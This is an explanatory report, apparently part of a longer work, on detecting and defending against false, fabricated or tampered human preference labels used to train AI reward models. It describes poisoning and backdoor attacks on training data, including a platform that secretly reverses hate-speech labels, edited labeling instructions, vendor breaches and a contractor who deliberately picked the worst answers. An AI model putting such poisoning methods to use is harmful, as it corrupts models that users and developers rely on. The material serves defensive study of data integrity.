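Some tests are more sensitive than accuracy. McNemar's test counts the comparisons that only one of two models gets right. In Wu's experiment with 10% of labels reversed, about 522 test comparisons went from right to wrong and 445 from wrong to right. These counts should be roughly equal if the two models were equally accurate, and a gap of 77 is about 2.5 standard deviations. When Wu paired clean models with corrupted ones, the test detected 10% corruption in 64% of the pairs and 20% corruption in all of them. Another test, which combined five training runs, detected every level of corruption.

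These tests need several training runs or a model known to be clean, and a lab that has just received a new batch may have neither. The lab could compare a model trained on the new batch with one trained on an older batch, but a significant result would only show that the batches differ, which could be due to harder prompts, revised instructions or new annotators. With more than 8,000 test comparisons, a one-point difference is often significant, and two honest vendors could easily differ by more than that.

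The lab can also check how strongly the model's scores correlate with answer length. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation rose from 0.16 after clean training to 0.22 with 10% of labels reversed and 0.29 with 30%. The model relied more on length as the labels became less informative. Annotators who always pick the longer answer would presumably also raise the correlation, so this check could detect some fabrication as well as random tampering.

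### Finding individual false labels

To find the false labels in a suspect batch, a lab can train a reward model on the data and look for labels with a high loss, meaning that the model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one.

Most such labels will be honest unless false ones are common. Suppose someone reverses a random 2% of labels on comparisons like the tenant's, where 82% of honest annotators prefer A. About 19% of the recorded labels will then favor B, but only one in 12 of those will be false, and the rest will come from people who preferred B. If someone reverses 10% instead, about one in three labels for B will be false.

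A difficult comparison can also have a high loss, and a false label can have a low loss if the model has already learned it. This may be why Pathmanathan and colleagues caught more of the deliberately chosen poisoned comparisons by removing those with low loss than by removing those with high loss.

The lab can avoid the second problem by judging each label with models that weren't trained on it. A lab with 25 vendors could train a separate reward model on each vendor's data, then have the 24 models trained on other vendors' data vote on each label. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested a similar method with six publicly available reward models, flagging a label when more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher.

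They then read 50 comparisons from HelpSteer2 that the committee had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct. The committee was therefore flagging bad prompts at least as much as bad annotators.

A committee of vendors' models would also flag any vendor whose annotators had different tastes. If one vendor hires attorneys and the others hire general readers, the attorneys' preference for careful answers could look like corruption. The lab could check this by sending some of the disputed comparisons to other attorneys. If those attorneys agree with the suspect labels, the labels probably reflect a difference in taste.

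Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look inside the reward model instead of only at its scores. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In their setup, up to 64 of 16,384 features are active at a time. The method has four steps:

1. Find the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers in safety data.
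2. Ask GPT-4o to rate how closely each of these features relates to safety, and keep those with the top rating. This left 32 features, such as refusing to give illegal guidance or using insulting language.
3. For each answer, add up the activity of the safe features, subtract that of the unsafe ones, and divide by the answer's length.
4. Subtract the rejected answer's result from the preferred answer's, and remove the comparisons where the difference is lowest.

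Removing 4% of about 102,000 comparisons raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more didn't raise the scores further, which Shi and colleagues suggest is because it discards rare but informative borderline cases. Some of the gain may be due to chance. When Shi and colleagues tried 11 variations of the method's settings on the smaller model, its score after removing 4% ranged from 91.8 to 93.9, and in three of the 11 it was lower than without any cleaning.

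The paper's examples show that the method can mistake an honest annotator who dislikes unnecessary refusals for a saboteur. One person asked how to poison the atmosphere in a story, and the annotator sensibly preferred an answer about foreboding descriptions to a refusal. That choice scored −1.39. Another annotator preferred help with making an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon, for personal use, to a refusal. That choice scored −3.94, lower than the −2.28 for a choice that actually favored help with misusing someone's personal information.

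Someone using SAFER also has to decide in advance which quality to examine. A search for safety features wouldn't find labels that favor one brand of car. The choice of test matters too. When the researchers used the same features to choose 5% of labels to reverse, the smaller model's safety score fell to 71.8 but its score for ordinary chat stayed at about 91, so a lab that measured only chat would have missed the damage.

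### Correcting the loss for random flips

If a lab can't find the false labels, it can try to make training less sensitive to them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability *e* of being flipped, independently of the others and of its content. They replace the DPO loss with

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{recorded label}) - e\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

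With *e* = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.333 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.333 times the loss on the reversed one. In the tenant example, the loss is 0.20 for A and 1.70 for B. If an annotator chose A and the file still records A, the corrected loss is 1.333 × 0.20 − 0.333 × 1.70, or −0.30. If someone flipped the label to B, the corrected loss is 2.20. Since the label is flipped 20% of the time, the corrected loss averages 0.20, exactly the loss on the annotator's real choice. The ordinary loss would average 0.50.

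The correction works only on average. It increases every label's influence on training, including that of the false labels, and relies on the true labels to outweigh the false ones. This makes training noisier, so the lab needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as much data for the same precision, which is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after randomly flipping 40% of the labels. A separate model scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss also did better than ordinary DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues without any added flips. These are small experiments with old models, and recognizing a positive review is much easier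 than most preference labeling. The lab also has to supply *e*. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-back data.

The correction fails when the flip rate depends on the content. If *q* is the share of recorded labels that prefer A on some kind of comparison, and *e* is the assumed flip rate, the corrected loss fits a share of (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). The table shows the result when the lab assumes a flip rate of 20% everywhere but the real rate varies by topic. In every row, 82% of honest annotators prefer A.

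| Real flip rate for the topic | Share recorded for A | Share the corrected loss fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 103% |
| 20% | 69% | 82% |
| 60% | 44% | 39% |
| 100% | 18% | −3% |

The correction gives the right result only in the second row. In the third, it makes the model favor B more strongly than the corrupted labels do. The impossible shares in the first and last rows mean the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else stops it. An attacker who flipped every label on one topic could cause both problems at once, making the model too confident in B on that topic and too confident in A elsewhere.

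*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to handle such cases with a neural network that estimates a flip probability for each comparison from the content and the relation between the two answers. But if someone reverses every label about tenants, the file looks exactly as it would if honest annotators preferred the other answers. Telling the two apart requires an assumption about what people prefer or evidence from outside the file.

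### Defending against a limited number of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* assumes only that an attacker flips at most *K* labels, whichever those are. Yang and colleagues showed that in simplified DPO, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The lab can therefore calculate before training how much a flip would matter for each comparison. This impact score is the same whether or not anyone has flipped the label, so flipping labels doesn't change how the comparisons rank.

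The simplest version, called Trim-K, removes the *K* comparisons with the largest impact scores and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to identify the false labels. It removes the places where a false label could do the most damage. For any set of up to *K* flips, the paper proves that the average gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + S}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

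where *N* is the number of comparisons, *S* is the sum of the *K* largest scores, and δ is the next largest score. The first term limits the error from discarding data, and the second limits the effect of any flips that remain.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 comparisons and sets *K* to 5,000. If the 5,000 largest scores average 0.12 and the next is 0.10, the first term is 0.011 and the second 0.005, for a total of 0.016. Without any defense, 5,000 flips could shift the average gradient by at most *S*/*N*, or 0.006. The formula for Trim-K includes *S*/*N*, so this form of the guarantee can never be better than having no defense. A tighter version in the paper replaces the first term with the actual error from discarding data. Trimming can therefore help if the model would have learned much the same from the discarded comparisons as from the rest.

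In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 labels in a dataset of Reddit preferences. They trained only the weights on 384 text features rather than a full language model. The table shows how far each method's model ended up from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, measured by the difference between their probabilities for 100 candidate answers. The penalty in some rows discourages the weights from moving far from their starting values. WDPO is an older method designed for changes in the mix of data.

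| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Flips on high-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

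Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Trim-K worked very well when the flipped comparisons were exactly the ones it removed. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped labels, along with many honest ones, and did worse than no defense. Adding the penalty to Trim-K helped, but most of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the trimming, and WDPO did slightly better still.

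The clean-label results assume that the lab knows there was no attack and sets *K* to zero. When the researchers instead set *K* to 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K ended up 0.018 away from the clean model. A softer version, which reduces the weight of high-impact comparisons rather than removing them, ended up 0.007 away. If the lab sets *K* too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

A 30% attack is also far larger than one a lab is likely to face. In smaller tests on three datasets, the researchers aimed label flips at a target model and varied how many they made. When they flipped 5% of the labels, Trim-K with the penalty ended up about twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO, or farther, so the defense did more harm than the attack. The defense beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets when they flipped 20% or 30%. The proofs cover only the simplified form of DPO, and they don't cover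 attackers who add comparisons or edit prompts, as attackers did in most of the backdoor experiments.

### Drop, down-weight or relabel

A lab that suspects a label can remove it, reverse it, or keep it with less influence. The choice should depend on the probability *x* that the label is false. Suppose the lab trains on the recorded label with weight 1 − *x* and on the reversed label with weight *x*. If the model scores both responses equally, the net effect on training is 1 − 2*x* times that of a trusted label. At *x* = 10%, the label keeps 80% of its influence. At 50% it keeps none, as if the lab had removed it. Reversing the label makes sense only when *x* is well above 50%.

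Few tests justify that much confidence. In the earlier example with 10% of labels reversed, about a third of the labels for B were false. Reversing every label for B would correct one label for every two it made wrong.

Yeh and Li tested removing flagged comparisons against reversing them. They applied five detection methods to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO each time, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. Removal gave a higher average score than reversal in 16 of the 20 cases. It also beat leaving the data unchanged in 13 cases, while reversal did so in three. The committee of six reward models was the most reliable detector, and removing the comparisons that most of its models flagged improved the score on every dataset.

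These results are less solid than they look. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the comparisons that a majority of the six-model committee flagged raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, but removing only the subset that all six flagged lowered it to 3.3. This reversal suggests that the scores depend heavily on chance or on details of training. Yeh and Li also say that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but when they removed that much by taking out the labels with the lowest margins, the average score beat that of uncleaned data in only three of eight tests.

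The judge was also a reward model. If a committee of reward models removes every label it disagrees with, another reward model will probably rate the result highly, whether or not people would. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known true labels, they can't tell how many false labels each method caught or how many good ones it removed.

Dropping labels because they disagree with a model also skews the remaining data. If a lab removes every label for B in the tenant example, the 82% preference for A becomes unanimous, and the reward model learns a certainty that no group of annotators expressed. The lab can avoid this by dropping labels based on their source rather than on which answer was chosen. If other evidence shows that an account's labels were random clicks for a week, the lab should drop all of the account's labels from that week, including the half that agree with the majority.

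## Labels changed after the annotator gave them

Dropping labels by their source works only if the lab can trust the record of where each label came from. The vendor usually keeps that record alongside the labels. Someone who can change a choice from A to B in the vendor's database may also be able to change the annotator's ID, the timestamp and the quality report the lab would use to check the choice.

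Most tests for fabrication assume that the annotator is dishonest and the record-keeper is honest. For example, a test for annotators who reverse their choices relies on recorded annotator IDs, and a test for hasty clicking relies on recorded times. If the record-keeper altered the labels, the lab needs evidence that the record-keeper couldn't access, such as the lab's own copy of the original choices or an answer key that the vendor never saw.

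### Known exposures at vendors

In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor, the vendor that pays 30,000 contractors, through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM to collect passwords and other credentials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

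Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had moved promptly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were examining it. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about these claims.

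Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated, and said the breach hadn't affected its users' data, Benzinga reported. Anthropic also investigated, and a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The commercial damage to Mercor seems to have been limited. By July, it had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers, and it was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

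These reports describe copying, which leaves the original file unchanged, and none describes an altered label. But credentials that let someone read a database sometimes also let them write to it, and none of the reports mentions anyone comparing Mercor's labels with an independent copy.

Copying records can also weaken later checks. If the stolen records show which comparisons are known-answer items, whoever has the records can recognize those items in future batches. A lab should therefore retire any known-answer items that a breached vendor had on file.

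Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, another large vendor, kept project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The documents covered work for Google, Meta and xAI. They included confidential instructions, contractors' private email addresses, and lists of workers whom Scale suspected of cheating. Scale said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

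Business Insider didn't report altered labels either. But an outsider who can edit the labeling instructions can skew the feedback without altering any labels. If the outsider adds an instruction to prefer shorter answers, honest annotators will follow it, and every label will match the annotator's actual choice. A lab should therefore check that annotators saw the instructions it approved, in addition to checking the labels.

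### When the training software alters the labels

Tampering can also happen after delivery, inside the software that trains the model. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a training platform that accepts a customer's preference data and secretly reverses the labels on one topic before training. The attacker needs control of the platform but no access to the vendor. The customer's copy of the data stays correct, so comparing it with the vendor's records would not reveal the tampering.

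The researchers took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, about a quarter of which contained hate speech according to a classifier. They reversed some or all of the labels on those comparisons and trained two small reward models, DistilBERT and GPT-2.

| Hate-speech labels reversed | Share of all labels | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | About 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
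| 50% | About 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | About 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Reversing about 390 labels, the smallest number tested, lowered accuracy by only one or two points. The GPT-2 figures don't fall steadily, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three chatbots with 117 million to 762 million parameters. They scored the chatbots' answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The scores shifted, generally downward, even when the platform had reversed only a quarter of the hate-speech labels. They don't report how often the chatbots produced hate speech, and the chatbots were tiny by 2026 standards, so it is hard to say how much the same attack would harm a modern one.

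The attacker could also be someone who modifies an open-source library. TRL, a library for this kind of training, had more than 8 million downloads when Entezami and Naseh wrote their paper. The LiteLLM attack shows that outsiders can get malicious code into a widely used library, although that code stole credentials rather than changing training data.

A lab could check whether its training software reversed any labels by training a second reward model on the same file with independently written software. If the original software had reversed the labels on one topic, the two models would disagree much more on that topic than on others.

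### The UltraFeedback bug

The best-documented case of widespread false labels in a preference dataset was an accident. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, giving each a written critique and an overall score. Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, read some of the highest-scoring preferred answers and found that several were plainly bad. Their critiques were highly negative, but their overall score was 10, the highest possible.

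Argilla reported the bug and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so the bug affected at most about 3% of them, far less than the "nearly half" that Wu mentions. According to Argilla, that figure came from a different decision. While the bug remained unfixed, the company replaced the overall score with the average of the ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. This changed the preferred answer in about 50% of cases, mostly in examples that the bug hadn't affected.

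Argilla could find the bug because the file held two records of the same judgment, and they contradicted each other. Human labels can be checked the same way if annotators explain their choices. A file that records a preference for answer A next to the explanation "B is more accurate" contains an error. This check works well against accidents but is weaker against tampering, because someone who can edit the labels can often edit the explanations too.

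### How many labels a lab has to check

Suppose someone has reversed a random 2% of the labels in a delivery of 100,000. The lab wants a 95% chance of detecting this and at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. It could ask other people or the original annotators to rejudge a sample of the comparisons. It could also compare the delivered labels with signed records made when the annotators chose.

All three methods count mismatches between the delivered label and something else. Let *d* be the mismatch rate in a clean delivery and *t* the share of labels that someone has reversed. A reversed label mismatches exactly where the original would have matched, so the mismatch rate becomes

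$$d' = (1-t)\,d + t\,(1-d) = d + t\,(1-2d)$$

The rate rises by *t* only if *d* is zero, and the rise gets smaller as *d* approaches 50%. The formula for known-answer items gives the number of labels to check, with *d* and *d*′ in place of the two match rates.

**Other people relabel.** If two honest people normally disagree on 35% of comparisons, tampering raises the disagreement rate to 35.6%. Detecting that increase would require relabeling the whole delivery, because the formula gives (1.897/0.006)², or about 100,000 labels.

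If the same annotators relabel and repeat 90% of their choices, tampering raises the mismatch rate from 10% to 11.6%. The formula then gives (1.225/0.016)², or about 5,900. A common shortcut uses the clean rate in both square roots and gives about 5,500.

The lab compares the delivered labels with the signed records. None should differ if the labels are clean, so a single unexplained difference is enough to flag the delivery. If 2% of labels were altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* labels includes none of them is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 149.

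The first two figures depend heavily on how often honest people disagree, and the assumptions above are fairly generous. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

| What the lab compares with the delivered label | Mismatches if clean | Mismatches with 2% altered | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's judgment, at Wu's agreement rate | 43.9% | 44.1% | About 650,000 |
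| Other people's judgment | 35% | 35.6% | About 100,000 |
| The same person's judgment, repeated 68% of the time | 32% | 32.7% | About 67,000 |
| The same person's judgment, repeated 90% of the time | 10% | 11.6% | About 5,900 |
| A signed record | 0% | 2% | 149 |

Even 100,000 new labels wouldn't be conclusive, because the calculation assumes the lab knows the normal disagreement rate exactly. If this delivery had slightly harder comparisons and honest people disagreed on 35.6% of them, the test would raise a false alarm 95% of the time. The lab could measure the normal rate on a trusted set of similar comparisons, but it would then need about 200,000 labels from each set.

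Asking the same annotators to repeat their judgments takes fewer labels but is harder to arrange. They have to judge the comparison again without seeing their recorded choice, because most people don't notice when someone presents a different answer as theirs. To keep the new answers out of the same compromised database, the lab also has to reach them without going through the vendor's system, but labs often don't know who the annotators are.

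The gap between the methods widens for smaller attacks. To detect changes to 0.5% of the labels, about the amount in the most efficient backdoor experiments, the lab would need about 1.6 million judgments from other people or 90,000 from the same people, but only 598 signed records.

Relabeling works much better when the lab knows which topics to check. If someone reversed every label on one topic, disagreement there would rise from 35% to 65%, and about 40 relabeled comparisons on that topic would reveal it. Searching 1,000 topics this way would take about 90 comparisons each, or 90,000 in total, to keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%. So the lab needs some idea of what an attacker would target, such as safety or a particular product.

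### How signed records work

A signed record lets the lab detect changes without having to trust the computer that stored the label. The process has five steps:

1. When the annotator clicks, the labeling page creates a record. This holds the prompt, both answers in the order shown, the choice, the time, and a pseudonym for the annotator.
2. A hash function turns the record into a short code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same record always gives the same code, but changing "A" to "B" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same code.
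3. A private key, a secret number, turns the code into a digital signature.
4. The record and its signature travel together to the vendor and on to the lab.
5. Before training, the lab computes the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If anyone has changed the record, the check fails.

A hash without a signature protects the record only if the lab gets the hash through a separate route from the record. Otherwise, someone who changes the record can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

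The signed record has to include both answers as well as the annotator's choice. If it contains only "comparison 4182, left answer preferred", someone can swap the left and right answers in the file, and the signature will still be valid even though the label now means the opposite.

Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal deleted records. Suppose a file has 1,000 labels on comparisons like the tenant's, 820 of them for A. Deleting half of the labels for A leaves 590 labels, all with valid signatures, of which 410 are for A. A's share falls from 82% to 69%, about the same as if someone had flipped a random fifth of all the labels.

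Linking the records into a chain solves this. Each hash covers the new record *r* and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

In a hash chain, removing or changing one record alters every later hash. If the lab stores the latest hash every hour, it can detect changes to any record more than an hour old. Engineers call this an append-only ledger because it still accepts new entries at the end.

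Checking millions of signatures takes little compute, so the lab has no reason to stop at 149. Checking the whole file identifies every altered label, whereas relabeling mostly shows that something is wrong with the batch.

### The official guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025) already covers some of this. It is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organizations that use AI, such as government departments and defense contractors, but it mentions data for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

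The agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. Reviewers may legitimately overrule annotators, and a lab that sees only a mismatch can't tell such a correction from tampering. A signed revision shows which account made the change. The figure of 149 holds only if every legitimate change has such a record. If vendors failed to document corrections to even 1% of labels, the lab would have to check several hundred labels and investigate the mismatches it found.

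The guidance also recommends an append-only, signed database of changes, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. A user who updates an entry should save the new version separately and document the change. Before each training run, the lab should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping training and auditing the whole database.

Some of the other advice fits preference labels less well. The agencies tell buyers to sign a dataset when they receive it, but a signature made on delivery can't reveal anything that happened at the vendor. They also suggest that buyers require suppliers to certify that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A vendor that hasn't noticed an intruder could honestly certify this.

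The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's behavior as more likely than gradual ones to indicate an attack. This rule is weak for preference data, because new instructions or a new group of honest annotators can change the labels overnight, and someone who alters a few labels in every weekly batch causes a gradual change.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since. It doesn't show that anyone read the answers, so an annotator who clicks at random or copies a chatbot's choice still produces a valid signature. The NSA and its partners make a similar point about content credentials, the signed metadata that records where a photograph or video came from. This metadata alone doesn't show whether the content is true.

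How well signing protects a record depends largely on who holds the private key. If the vendor's server signs the records, an intruder who controls the server can alter a choice before signing it, or sign a false record later. Putting the key on the annotator's device removes that risk, but the vendor normally supplies the labeling page, and a compromised page could display one choice while signing another. A lab can reduce this risk by running the page itself and receiving a copy of each record as soon as the annotator clicks.

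Even this arrangement wouldn't expose a vendor that invents annotators. The survey firms that paid "ants" to pose as members of the public could have given each false identity its own key. If a lab's vendor did the same, the lab would hold a complete, unaltered record of fabricated judgments, so it would still need the tests for fabrication and independent proof that the annotators exist.

Signing also can't reveal changes made before the labels were signed. If a lab bought unsigned labels, its best evidence is the oldest independent copy, such as a backup from the time of delivery or the annotators' own work logs. That copy can reveal only changes made after it was created.

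### Known-answer items and multiple vendors

Known-answer items can reveal tampering even when labels aren't signed, provided the vendor doesn't know which items they are. Vendors often use their own known-answer items to manage annotators, but an intruder at the vendor may be able to see the answers and leave the labels on those items unchanged. The lab should therefore add its own items to the comparisons it sends out, keep the answers on its own systems, and score the items from the delivered file instead of relying on the vendor's report.

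The lab needs enough known-answer items from each annotator to find a bad one, but it can pool everyone's items to find tampering spread across a whole delivery. Suppose honest annotators match the known answer on 92% of clear items. Reversing a random 2% of labels lowers this to 90.3%, and by the formula, the lab needs about 4,400 items to detect the drop. If one comparison in 20 is a known-answer item, a delivery of 100,000 comparisons contains 5,000 of them, which is just enough.

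This test covers the whole path from the annotator's screen to the lab's file. But it can't distinguish tampering from slightly more careless work, since either could lower the match rate by 1.7 points. It also misses tampering limited to one topic unless some of the items are about that topic.

A lab that uses several vendors can also check their labels by sending some comparisons to two of them. For scattered changes, this is the same as asking other people to relabel, so detecting changes to 2% of labels would take about 100,000 shared comparisons. The check is more useful against changes to one topic, because about 40 shared comparisons on that topic could reveal a complete reversal. The lab would then need a third judgment, from another vendor or its own staff, to find out which file was wrong.

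The protection also depends on the vendors having separate systems. Thousands of companies were exposed to the same malicious LiteLLM releases, so one attack could reach several of a lab's vendors at once. Before relying on one vendor to check another, a lab should ask which software and cloud accounts the two share.

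## How data vendors and labs audit labels today

Vendors decide who may label, review some of the work and remove some of the workers before a lab can run its own tests. Outsiders know about this from privacy policies, leaked instructions, workers who mostly speak anonymously, and company statements to reporters. Most of this information concerns two vendors, Mercor and Scale AI, and others may work differently. Scale runs Outlier, a platform where freelancers write prompts and rank answers, and a sister platform called Remotasks.

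### Identity checks and the trade in accounts

Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), contributors may have to submit a selfie and a photo of a government ID when they sign up, and repeat the check at regular intervals. Scale and its contractor Persona can use these images to measure the contributor's face, and Scale keeps the measurements for up to two years after the contributor last uses the service. Scale may also give customers a contributor's name, location and qualifications to show that it has verified their identity. A lab could therefore audit these identity checks by requesting the records, although many labs seem to know little about who labels their data.

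An identity check at sign-up establishes who opened an account, but not who does the work. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes how people buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Outlier pays according to the country where a contractor lives, so an account registered in Europe or North America is worth more to a worker in Kenya than a Kenyan one. The owner and the worker split the pay. One worker said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half.

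The reporters tested the trade by trying to get accounts themselves. A stranger began to open an Outlier account in one reporter's name, but the reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they never learned whether the account would have passed. They also paid $100 for a finished account and received nothing. Some of this market is therefore theft, and the sellers' figures, such as one seller's claim of ten new accounts a day, are advertising. The workers gave better evidence. Two people in Kenya sent images of work they said they had done on Canadian and Italian accounts.

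Another Kenyan, who said he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts without his knowing why. If he was telling the truth, one team had held 40 verified identities, and Outlier had caught all of them. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it can be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Outlier didn't answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that the company also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

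Someone using a rented account can still label honestly, but account rental weakens every other test. A team that rented 40 accounts would control 7,200 labels if each account supplied 180, the average in the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. That would be 7.2% of a 100,000-label dataset, more than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for their backdoor. Any method that estimates annotators' reliability from their agreement would also count the accounts as 40 independent opinions.

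### Qualification tests and Scale's work for Google

Vendors and labs also test whether candidates can do the job. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers had candidates rank answers, compared the rankings with their own and aimed for about 75% agreement. A test like this selects for sharing the researchers' taste as well as for good judgment. It also can't show whether someone will keep making an effort after passing.

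Scale's work for Google shows what can happen when a vendor skips this step. In 2025 Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a program that was supposed to provide Google with specialists. Landymore summarizes Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what the documents call spam: gibberish, false information and explanations written by ChatGPT. A former manager at Remotasks told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked the degrees, and that the department that assigned workers once put 800 spammers on the manager's team. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid and that some came back after Scale removed them.

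According to the documents, Scale's response also included calls to turn away or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. That would shut out every honest worker in those countries and probably raise the price of accounts registered elsewhere.

A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Both accounts could be largely true. A memo about spam shows that someone at Scale noticed some of it, and the former manager complained that there weren't enough people to find the rest. Only Google's records of what it received and rejected could show how much got through. Most of the spam Inc. described was writing that a supervisor can recognize as gibberish, but a supervisor could not have recognized random clicks on comparisons in the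 same program by looking at them.

### Reviewers and the search for AI use

On many projects, some contractors review the work of others. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes how these reviewers look for copied work on OpenAI's projects, which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work.

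One document sets rules for reviewers:

- They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors aren't reliable.
- They may not use AI themselves, even to translate or to correct grammar.
- They may not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because people who know the clues can hide them more easily.
- They should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

The clues include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. The ban on detectors is a change from the Google project, where supervisors were advised to run submissions through a similar tool called ZeroGPT.

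Clues to chatbot use are often not independent, so a pattern of them can be weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who writes formulaic business English for a living may repeat words and overuse dashes for the same reason, so the second clue adds little to the first. Fast completion is also weak evidence, since the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than everyone else.

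Nearly all of these clues are in written text, so they could help a reviewer recognize a copied rubric or explanation but not a copied click.

Reviewers also have no confirmed answers to check their judgments against. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in Slack and ask whether they are AI, and that "usually the answer is yes". But the people answering are other contractors looking at the same text. If a reviewer wrongly accuses an honest colleague, the reviewer and the vendor may never learn of the mistake.

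Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A company spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The statement includes no explanation of how Mercor confirms AI use. One of the contractors admitted to using AI, so at least one dismissal was correct.

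### A worker who chose the worst answer

A fourth contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response to sabotage the models, which is poisoning. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random, which is fabrication. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes real preference labels rather than simulated ones.

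The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people rate prompts too. The contractor is probably right about the model's general behavior. One person's 180 labels make up less than 0.2% of a dataset of 100,000, far below the roughly 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to make a model generally more harmful.

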